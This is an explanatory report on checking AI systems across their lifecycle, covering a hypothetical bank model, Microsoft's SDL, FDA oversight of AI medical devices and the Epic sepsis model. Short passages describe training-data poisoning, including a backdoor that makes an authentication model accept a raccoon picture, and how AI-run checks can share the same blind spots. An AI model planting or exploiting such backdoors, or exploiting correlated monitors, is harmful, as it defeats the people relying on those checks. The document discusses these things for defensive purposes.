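# Lifecycle-based oversight of AI systems: strengths and limitations

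## The stages of an AI system's life and the checks at each

Lifecycle oversight means checking an AI system at each stage of its existence, from initial planning to shutdown. A single inspection at any stage will miss some problems, because AI systems go wrong in different ways at different times. For example, bad data introduces faults long before release, while a change in who uses the system causes problems afterwards.

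The usual list of stages comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022) lists six: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The framework also distinguishes a system "in the lab", before deployment, from one "in the field", after it. A check in the lab can prevent a harm, but a check in the field can mostly only detect a harm and keep it from spreading.

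The developer that builds an AI system and the deployer that puts it to use can each check their own work or hire an outside auditor. A regulator can also step in where a law such as the EU AI Act gives it the power. A company's own staff can see everything but have reasons to want the launch to go ahead, so outsiders are more independent even though they see less. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* holds each participant accountable according to its role, its context and its ability to act, so several organisations can be responsible for checking the same system.

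Some checks are gates, which a system must pass before it can move to the next stage. Others, such as a monthly chart of errors, only produce information and can't stop a system unless somebody has the authority to act on them.

### Six stages and an ending

A hypothetical bank wants a model to score applications for personal loans. The score, from 0 to 100, estimates the risk that the applicant will fail to repay. Above 70, the system recommends refusal, but a loan officer makes the decision. The bank builds and uses the model itself, so it is both developer and deployer.

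The first stage is planning and design, where the main risk is choosing the wrong target for the model to predict. The bank wants to know who will repay, but its records show who missed three payments in the first year, and some of those people later repay in full. The check is a written impact assessment, in which the team states the system's purpose, the people it will affect and the results the model must reach before release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to set such requirements at this stage and use them in later decisions about whether to proceed. A team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the model has already met. The signed assessment is the evidence for this check, and the head of lending can still cancel the project at almost no cost because nothing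 has been built.

The planners also have to prepare the later checks. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes an internal governance scheme, tested with a large Finnish financial company, that includes designing the performance monitoring and periodic "health checks" before there is a system to monitor. One practical reason, according to Ee and colleagues, is that developers who think about logging late may write code that makes key events hard to record or interpret. The bank therefore has to decide at this stage to store each score with its inputs, or nobody will be able to explain a refusal a year later.

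Next the bank collects its records of past loans. These show repayment only for the people it lent to, so the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The records can also have missing incomes or duplicate loans, and they are vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change how the finished model behaves. A reviewer therefore traces where each batch of records came from, looks for tampering and compares the people in the records with the people who actually apply. The review produces a description of the dataset, including its sources and known gaps. The manager responsible for the data can withhold it from the modelling team until the gaps are small enough or at least documented.

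While building the model, a developer notices that one field predicts missed payments almost perfectly. The field counts the reminder letters sent to each customer, and the bank only sends these after a missed payment. The count is always zero for new applicants, so the model performs very well on old records but is useless for assessing new applications. Training picks up any pattern that improves the fit, including one based on postcodes that correlate with ethnicity. The check at this stage is a review of the inputs and code by a second person, plus a comparison with a much simpler model, because a huge improvement over the simple one is suspicious. The evidence is a version history complete enough for someone outside the project to rebuild the same model. The reviewer can withhold approval, but reviewer and developer often work in the same team and both want the model to launch.

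People who did not build the model should test it. The OECD framework assigns both building and verifying models to developers and modellers, but *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a final security review of Microsoft's software by a team independent of the programmers. The bank also uses an independent validation team, which runs the model on old applications that the developers never saw, compares error rates between age groups and regions, and checks the results against the pass mark in the plan. The team's report is the evidence for this stage, and the team can refuse to sign off. The test can still make the model look better than it is. If the test records come from the same files as the training records, they have the same gap, and the model will pass.

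Deployment connects the model to the bank's other software and its staff. If the branch software sends monthly income where the model expects yearly income, every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of their actual income, and no test on stored records could have revealed the error. Loan officers may also start treating the model's recommendation as final. So the bank begins with a pilot in five branches, where officers decide as before while the model scores the same applications without showing them the results. A compliance officer also confirms that the arrangement is legal. The pilot produces a record of every case in which the officer and the model disagreed. The head of operations can hold back the wider launch, and in some fields a regulator can too.

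The longest stage is the system's use after deployment. Interest rates rise, the bank launches a phone app and younger people start to apply, so a model that fitted last year's customers fits this year's less well. This is drift, a change in a system's performance because its data, users or surroundings have changed. Post-deployment monitoring is meant to detect drift by collecting evidence of how the system performs in use, and to ensure that someone acts on it. The bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but loans take a year or more to go bad, so it also tracks earlier signs, such as the share of applications refused and the ages of applicants. The evidence comes from logs and from reports of incidents, which are events in which the system caused harm or nearly did. Someone on duty needs the authority to send all applications back to human officers the same day. The OECD's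 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in 2024, calls for mechanisms of this sort, so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

Retirement can come at any point during operation, and it is easy to do badly. The debt-collection department may have been using the loan scores without telling anyone. If the bank stops maintaining the model but leaves it running, those scores get worse with nobody monitoring them. Before the switch-off, the bank searches for everything that depends on the score, tests the replacement and decides which records to keep. It needs a closing record because a customer refused a loan in March may complain two years later. The useful veto at this stage lets the owner of any dependent system delay the switch-off until the replacement works.

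### From a straight line to a loop

Much of this approach comes from software security. In 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo that made trustworthy computing the company's highest priority. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, the most visible response was the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, a set of practices for catching security problems early instead of adding security at the end. Microsoft made the SDL mandatory in 2004.

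Lipner and Howard describe what it required. Each product team got a security adviser at the planning stage. During design, the team did threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want from each component and how they could reach it. During coding, it ran automated scans and "fuzzing", which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Two to six months before completion, the central security team held a Final Security Review to decide whether the software was ready for customers. After release, the company studied each reported flaw for lessons about the earlier stages.

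Lipner and Howard insisted that this process "is in fact a spiral", since programmers often return to the requirements and the design while writing code. On a diagram it looks like what engineers call a waterfall, in which work flows one way from requirements to release. Their rule for the final review was that if hired attackers found many holes, the earlier stages had failed, and the team should go back to those stages rather than patch the holes and ship.

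Faster releases were the main reason the linear process stopped working. A review months before completion suits a product that ships every year or two, but by 2024 Microsoft's online services were shipping daily or several times a day, too often to hold such a review for each release (Microsoft, 2024). The company moved to measuring security throughout development, with software that automatically stores the data behind each decision that a requirement has been met. It also revises the requirements, and in 2023 it added six, retired six and gave 19 a major update. Other firms had adopted a similar approach through DevSecOps (development, security and operations), which became popular in the early 2010s. Diagrams of DevSecOps often take the form of an infinity sign, with monitoring feeding into the next round of planning. Ee and colleagues note that DevSecOps still had no single agreed definition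 by 2023, and that the waterfall model is still useful in fields like avionics, where safety calls for a more rigid process.

AI systems also have to return to earlier stages because a model's behaviour depends on data about the world, and the world changes. When the bank's monitoring finds drift, the bank goes back to the data stage to collect new records, then retrains the model and tests it again. Lifecycle diagrams don't settle which kinds of change should reopen which gates. New training data should clearly send the model through every later check. Moving the cut-off from 70 to 65 is a harder case because it changes who gets a loan without changing the model, so a bank that checks only models would let it through unchecked.

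The OECD's list changed in a similar way, but less. Its 2019 definition had four phases, the first of which combined planning, data and model building. In a later review, the OECD (2024) found that its own staff and the US standards institute NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, had already switched to a flatter list that was easier to read. The OECD adopted such a list in its May 2024 revision, which included the adaptation of existing models in the building phase and made retirement a separate phase. Both definitions describe the phases as iterative and not necessarily sequential.

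### The case for checking early and late

The most familiar argument for early checks is that a fault costs less to fix when it is found early, because fewer other parts depend on it. Engineers call checking earlier "shifting left", after diagrams that show development running from left to right. Ee and colleagues compare finding a fault late to building a skyscraper and then learning that some of the steel rods in its concrete are defective.

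Evidence from software doesn't support a general rule that faults take more effort to fix the later they are found. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from around the world, conducted between 2006 and 2014. It was, to the researchers' knowledge, the largest published study of the question. Fixing an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. Late fixes can still take more effort in particular projects, but developers can't assume that early checking will save more effort than it takes. The study also covers software from before the present generation of AI models, in which a programmer can often repair a fault by editing a few lines. A fault in training data may force the developer to collect data again and retrain. That is a reason to expect delay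 to matter more for AI than for ordinary software, though the study did not measure this.

A better argument is that some faults are nearly impossible to detect later. Microsoft (2026), in an account of how it is extending the SDL to AI, imagines an attacker who poisons an authentication model's training data so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Anyone with that picture could then get in. A tester could try thousands of ordinary images and find nothing wrong, because the model handles those correctly. Someone could find the fault by inspecting the training data or by happening to test a picture of a raccoon.

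Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but they struggle to remove it once the model has learned it. Ee and colleagues therefore favour research into filtering training data before training begins, to remove material such as studies on enhancing pathogens. They concede that a model may still piece together harmful answers from harmless sources.

Other faults don't exist until the system is in use, so earlier checks can't find them. Lipner and Howard argued that even flawless software would become insecure once somebody invented a new attack. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation, quoted by Ee and colleagues, that further training and new ways of prompting could make the same underlying model more capable after release. The bank's drift is another example, since it didn't exist at launch.

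Microsoft's early record with the process as a whole is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lipner and Howard report that Windows Server 2003, the company's first operating system to go through most of the process, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000, which had not gone through it. The web server in Windows Server 2003 had a single bulletin in two years. They called firm conclusions premature because the samples were small and the periods short, and Microsoft was also assessing its own work.

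Another difficulty is that the figures, though decent evidence for intensive checking, are weak evidence that checking early made the difference. The big "security push" on Windows Server 2003, a burst of code review and testing, took place near the end, in the verification phase, because the product happened to be at that stage when the company decided to act in early 2002. Lipner and Howard call this a historical accident.

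### What three gates catch

A series of checks catches more faults when the checks don't all miss the same ones. Suppose a system starts with 100 faults and goes through three checks. The first catches 40% of the faults that reach it, the second 50% and the third 60%. If the checks fail independently, 60 faults get past the first, 30 past the second and 12 past the third. Together they stop 88 faults, more than any one of them would stop alone.

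Now suppose that 20 of the 100 faults can't be detected at any gate. Each gate catches the same share as before, but only of the detectable faults.

| | Faults left if the gates can see all 100 | Faults left if 20 are invisible to every gate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After gate 1 (catches 40%) | 60 | 68 |
| After gate 2 (catches 50%) | 30 | 44 |
| After gate 3 (catches 60%) | 12 | about 30 |

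The number of surviving faults more than doubles, and 20 of them would get past any number of further gates with the same blind spot. A weaker gate without that blind spot can therefore remove more faults than a stronger one that shares it. Suppose the developer adds a fourth gate. If it catches 90% of the visible faults but has the same blind spot as the others, the total falls from about 30 to about 21. If it catches only 40% of faults, but does so across all of them, the total falls to about 18.

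The bank has this kind of blind spot. Its data review, tests and monitoring all rely on the repayment records of people who got loans, so none of them will show if the model is wrong about people the bank has always turned down. Running these checks more often won't help. The bank could instead lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject, and see who repays. This check is crude and costs money, but it would provide the repayment records that the other checks lack.

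In real systems the overlap is rarely that simple, and it can be much worse. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection.

A single event can defeat most of a system's safeguards, as in an accident that Ee and colleagues retell. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only one switch prevented the explosion.

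The same worry now applies to the checkers, because developers increasingly use AI models to write, defend and test software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a security lifecycle works because its stages fail independently, and that they stop doing so when similar models do every job. The testing model then tends to overlook the same flaws that the building model tends to introduce. The paper cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If so, better models could make each check stronger but the checks less independent of one another.

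### Where the rules place their attention

*The MIT AI Governance Map*, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether the people who write AI rules spread their attention across the stages or concentrate on a few. Together with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researchers used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents from a CSET archive as of 23 March 2026. Among other things, the model rated how far each document covers each of the OECD's six stages.

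The texts mention risks most often for deployment and for operation and monitoring, and less often for data collection and processing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and recommends more attention to risk at the data stage. A few broad concerns, including security, privacy and lack of transparency, appear at all six stages. Risks to society at large and risks specific to the most advanced models tend to appear at only a few stages.

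The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating these results as representative of the world, because the archive consists mainly of American government texts in English, most of them federal and many of them proposals. It also found that the language model tends to credit a document with covering a topic whenever governance language is present. Human checking has been light. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents for the pilot before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the sorting. A fuller validation study is still under way.

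There is also a problem of interpretation that better software wouldn't fix. Most harm happens in use, so a text about risk naturally discusses use. Mentioning a stage is also different from imposing a duty at that stage. For example, a rule that bans the release of any model without documented training data appears to regulate deployment, but its effect falls on the data stage.

Still, Ee and colleagues came to a compatible view in 2023 after reading the policy proposals for the most advanced models, which they found heavily weighted towards testing, evaluation and repairs late in development. Neither piece of evidence is strong, but both suggest that the earliest stages get less attention than the later ones. Checks that begin only once a model is finished mostly examine its outputs, so a poisoned or lopsided training file can get past all of them.

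## Medical devices in the United States, where one manufacturer answers for the whole life

Lifecycle oversight should be easiest when one organisation is responsible for every stage, and medical devices in the United States come close to that. Software that diagnoses patients or helps treat them counts as a medical device under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and the FDA holds the manufacturer responsible from design to recall. If a hospital's software starts missing tumours, the manufacturer has to find out why and fix it. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

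Under the FDA's total product life cycle approach, a manufacturer plans the design, testing, sale and maintenance of a device together, so that evidence from the device's use can lead to design changes.

### From design to recall

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes hypothetical intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The FDA published the current version of the guidance in August 2025.

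The manufacturer first needs a quality system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product and for keeping records. American law requires this, whereas the bank in the earlier example chose to write down its plans. Since 2 February 2026, the legal requirements have followed ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). For the alarm software, the records would include the definition of "unstable" and the reasons for choosing the training data.

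The manufacturer then makes a marketing submission, which is the main checkpoint. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to show with scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Almost all AI devices take a third route, 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. They found that 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and only two through premarket approval.

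A 510(k) submission does not have to include a clinical trial. The manufacturer has to show that the device is similar enough to its predicate, which is easier than showing that patients do better with it. The predicate can be a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled. The FDA must refuse premarket approval if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules, but it can withhold a 510(k) clearance for that reason only if the failure is likely to create a serious risk to health.

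Many manufacturers do test their devices on patient data anyway. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the public documents for 505 of the 903 devices. The documents for another 218 stated that there had been no such study, and those for the other 180 gave no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that the manufacturer ran the software on existing patient records. Only 41 were prospective studies without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents didn't give the design of the other 259. Separate results for men and women were available for 145 devices. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the public can see, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software has to rely mostly on the public documents.

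The next check is the label, which tells users what the device is for, which patients it suits and how well it performed. The label also limits what the manufacturer can claim. A company that sells an alarm for patients who are already unstable can't start advertising it as a way to predict instability hours ahead without going back to the FDA.

Once hospitals are using the device, manufacturers must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and nurses can report problems voluntarily. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE. If there is a serious fault, the manufacturer can recall the device, usually without an order from the FDA. A recall can mean taking the product off the market or, for software, sending out a corrected version.

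In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that brings these stages together for AI. The 67-page draft covers data, bias, user interfaces and risk management, Al-Faruque reports, and includes advice on when manufacturers should describe their post-deployment monitoring plans in the marketing submission. The FDA could then examine the plan before deciding whether to allow the device on the market. Monitoring matters because a device can get worse without producing a reportable incident. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the software becomes slightly less accurate, the change may go unreported.

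The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA listed it as a second-tier priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. Two industry associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, have asked for changes. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they object that the draft takes a one-size-fits-all approach designed for complex AI and doesn't address simpler systems. Even a final version would only make recommendations, since FDA guidance does not create legal duties by itself.

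### Updates agreed in advance

Lifecycle diagrams don't specify which changes should send a system back for review, a question that arises whenever a manufacturer improves its model. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. If every retraining needed one, manufacturers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

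The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device, and if the FDA authorises both, it can later make the listed changes without asking again. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the pass mark for each test.
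- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

Suppose the alarm software goes off too often, and nurses are starting to ignore it. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many unstable patients as the original. The FDA's example leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The retrained model halves the false alarms and catches 89.5%, with a confidence interval from 88.6% to 90.4%. The whole interval is above the 88% minimum, so the update passes. The manufacturer changes the label, informs users and records the change in its quality system. If a smaller test had given the same 89.5% with an interval from 87% to 92%, the update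 would have failed, because the true loss could be more than two points.

In this example, every update is compared with the original device. If each version only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could take the software from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The law has a similar safeguard for 510(k) clearance. When a competitor uses the alarm as its predicate, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after it has received its own clearance.

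Suppose the retrained model can also detect signs of instability before it begins. This may be a real improvement, and the manufacturer would like to advertise it, but the plan had no method for testing predictions, so the new claim needs a new submission. A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so that update also needs a new submission.

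These limits have legal force even though the guidance doesn't. A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

The plan is probably the best part of the American system for lifecycle oversight, because the manufacturer has to commit to a pass mark before it sees the results. The FDA still has to trust the manufacturer a good deal, since it reviews the test in advance but the manufacturer runs it and decides whether the update has passed. The plan also covers only changes to the device, so it doesn't address drift unless somebody notices it and retrains the model. The guidance asks manufacturers how they will monitor performance in patient subgroups and whether they can return to an earlier version, but a manufacturer can answer that extra monitoring is unnecessary if it explains why.

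### What the recall studies found

Recalls are one way to judge how well premarket review works. If devices with weak evidence pass review and then fail, they should be recalled more often than devices with good evidence. Two studies have tested this for AI devices, and their results appear at first to agree.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices (6.3%) to 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

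Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 recall events, about 43%, came within a year of clearance. This is a share of recalls; they estimate that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without one. The share is high partly because the devices are so new. For example, any recall by November of a device cleared in early 2024 had to be an early one. They say their figure is about double the one for all 510(k) devices, but the older devices in that comparison may have had more time to build up late recalls.

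Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analyzed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, 43 of which had been recalled. They estimated that recalls came at a rate about 39% higher for devices whose public documents didn't say whether there had been a clinical study than for devices with a clinical study (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). A hazard ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower recall rate, no difference or a much higher rate.

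Ren and colleagues nonetheless describe missing information as associated with more recalls. They used a fairly low threshold, an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The table gives their raw counts and the model's estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it.

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
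|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a study have three times the recall rate of devices with one, but most of that gap disappears in the statistical model. One reason may be hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with a physical product, but only 2.1% of the software-only ones. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a faulty cable. If products with hardware also tend to lack clinical studies, recalls caused by hardware would be wrongly attributed to the missing studies. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their figure of 2.8 could be too high. But Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero, and with only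 43 recalled devices it could have hidden a real effect.

The two studies also count different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault that affects three products can count three times among their 182 events. It is therefore fairer to compare the numbers of recalled devices, 60 and 43. Their list was about three months more recent and had 47 more devices, but that probably explains only part of the difference, since nearly all of those 47 would have been too new to have had a recall. The rest may come from how each team matched devices to recall records, but neither paper shows whether it does.

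Recalls cover only problems that somebody found and the manufacturer acted on. When software misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may not learn of it for years. A device with no recalls could be excellent, or it could be one that few hospitals use and nobody checks. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure leads to rushed launches. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units and have larger departments for tracking complaints, in which case some of their recalls show that monitoring works. The recall count also leaves out software fixes that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls.

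Incident reports have gaps as well. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some of those manufacturers may have found the fault themselves, and the search may have missed reports filed under a different product name. Still, anyone relying only on these public sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

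Among the recalled devices that had reports, the most common problem was how people used them, including cases where they didn't use the software as the manufacturer expected. This is a weak point even in a system with one responsible manufacturer, because the manufacturer isn't present when the software is used. A hospital can test a model on its own patients before using it, but FDA clearance doesn't require this.

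### Test before sale or monitor afterwards?

Supporters of more testing before sale can point out that many hospitals use the same software, so a single fault can cause the same mistake in all of them. Doctors may not notice, because in ordinary practice they don't have the right answer to compare with the software's. In a trial, researchers can establish the right answer independently. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the 2025 recall study, argued in Optometry Times (2025) that if AI devices are to be widely used, "we've got to test them on real people."

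MedTech Dive reports that Dai has also said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same is true of AI devices that have not been recalled. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, only 53 had a clearly prospective study.

The best argument against relying on premarket review is that even the strictest review lets many faulty devices through. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues on 193 high-risk treatment devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% of them had been subject to a serious recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

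Trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose a device seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial with 300 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Once 100,000 patients have used the device, about 100 will have been seriously harmed. A trial before sale also can't detect drift that begins two years later.

Most of the devices behind the 35.2% were implants, and nearly a third supported or sustained life, so they would have had more serious recalls than image-reading software under any system. The figure therefore doesn't show that trials don't help. The same study also has evidence in favor of testing before sale. About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before the device went on sale, most often in its design, so there was a chance to find them in testing. The most serious class of recall affected 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no comparison group,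 against 6.3% of devices whose trial compared several groups of patients at the same time. Only 20 devices had such a recall, so these percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that the quality of a trial matters.

Testing also takes time, and if a device helps patients, some will go without it in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument on behalf of manufacturers and other businesses in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it expects AI to bring better diagnosis to communities with few doctors. Long trials are a further problem for AI devices because the manufacturer may have a better model by the time the results arrive.

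All of this depends on the devices helping patients, and there is very little evidence on whether they do. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and only three devices had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay (2026). Many of the others may well be useful. But a manufacturer that wants to skip a trial because patients need the device now is assuming that the device helps them, which is what the trial would test.

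The case for early access also depends on effective monitoring, and much of the current monitoring relies on people noticing and reporting problems. Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a rigorous study, since good results may add few sales and bad ones could end them. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. Patients would get the device early, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to finish the study. But hospitals might depend on the device by the deadline, and the FDA would be under pressure to extend the clearance, which would become permanent in practice if the FDA always did so.

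The right balance between testing before sale and monitoring afterwards probably depends on the device. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on both for devices that use generative AI. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. By that standard, a trial before sale makes most sense for software that acts without a doctor checking each result, because there may be nobody to catch its mistakes. For software that only moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, an expiring clearance seems better, provided the radiologist still reads every scan and the FDA is willing to let the clearance lapse.

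## The Epic sepsis model, built by a vendor and run by hospitals

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. Since 2018 it has also offered them a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single organisation is responsible for the model throughout its life, as one would be for an FDA-regulated device. Epic built it, but each hospital decides whether to turn it on, the minimum score that triggers a warning and who receives the warning. Because the work is split between Epic and hundreds of hospitals, each side can assume that the other has checked the model.

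Hospitals want such a warning because sepsis is easy to miss early on and delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Every 15 minutes, the model uses vital signs, test results, drugs and other data from each adult patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert.

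### How the model spread

A hospital that keeps its records in Epic's software can get the model from its existing supplier, and the patient data is already in place. Epic had 41.3% of the American inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with Epic's software were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals with other systems.

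The model received little outside checking, and its first version reached hospitals without FDA clearance, which was common for software of this kind. MedCity News (2021) surveyed hospitals and found several using algorithms to predict Covid-19 or its progression, none of which the FDA had cleared. It was up to the hospitals to find out whether such tools worked on their own patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that the federal health department later required certified developers of health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. This requirement helps hospitals that want to test a tool but doesn't require them to do so.

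### What the first version missed

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

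The AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, so a nurse can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect or how many will be correct. To measure this, the researchers set the alert threshold at 6. The model then produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, which gives a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the sepsis patients whom the model flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time.

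Epic's figure was higher mostly because it counted differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

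The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, and an evaluation then counts the doctor's suspicion as the model's prediction. The bank's model had the same problem with its count of reminder letters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study used scores from the whole hospital stay. Dutta and colleagues report that this fell to 47% (an AUC of 0.47) with only the scores from before treatment began, slightly worse than chance.

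Some evidence supports the model. Dutta and colleagues describe one study that found an AUC of 0.83 for the first version, and a 44% fall in the odds of dying from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. But the study identified patients from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

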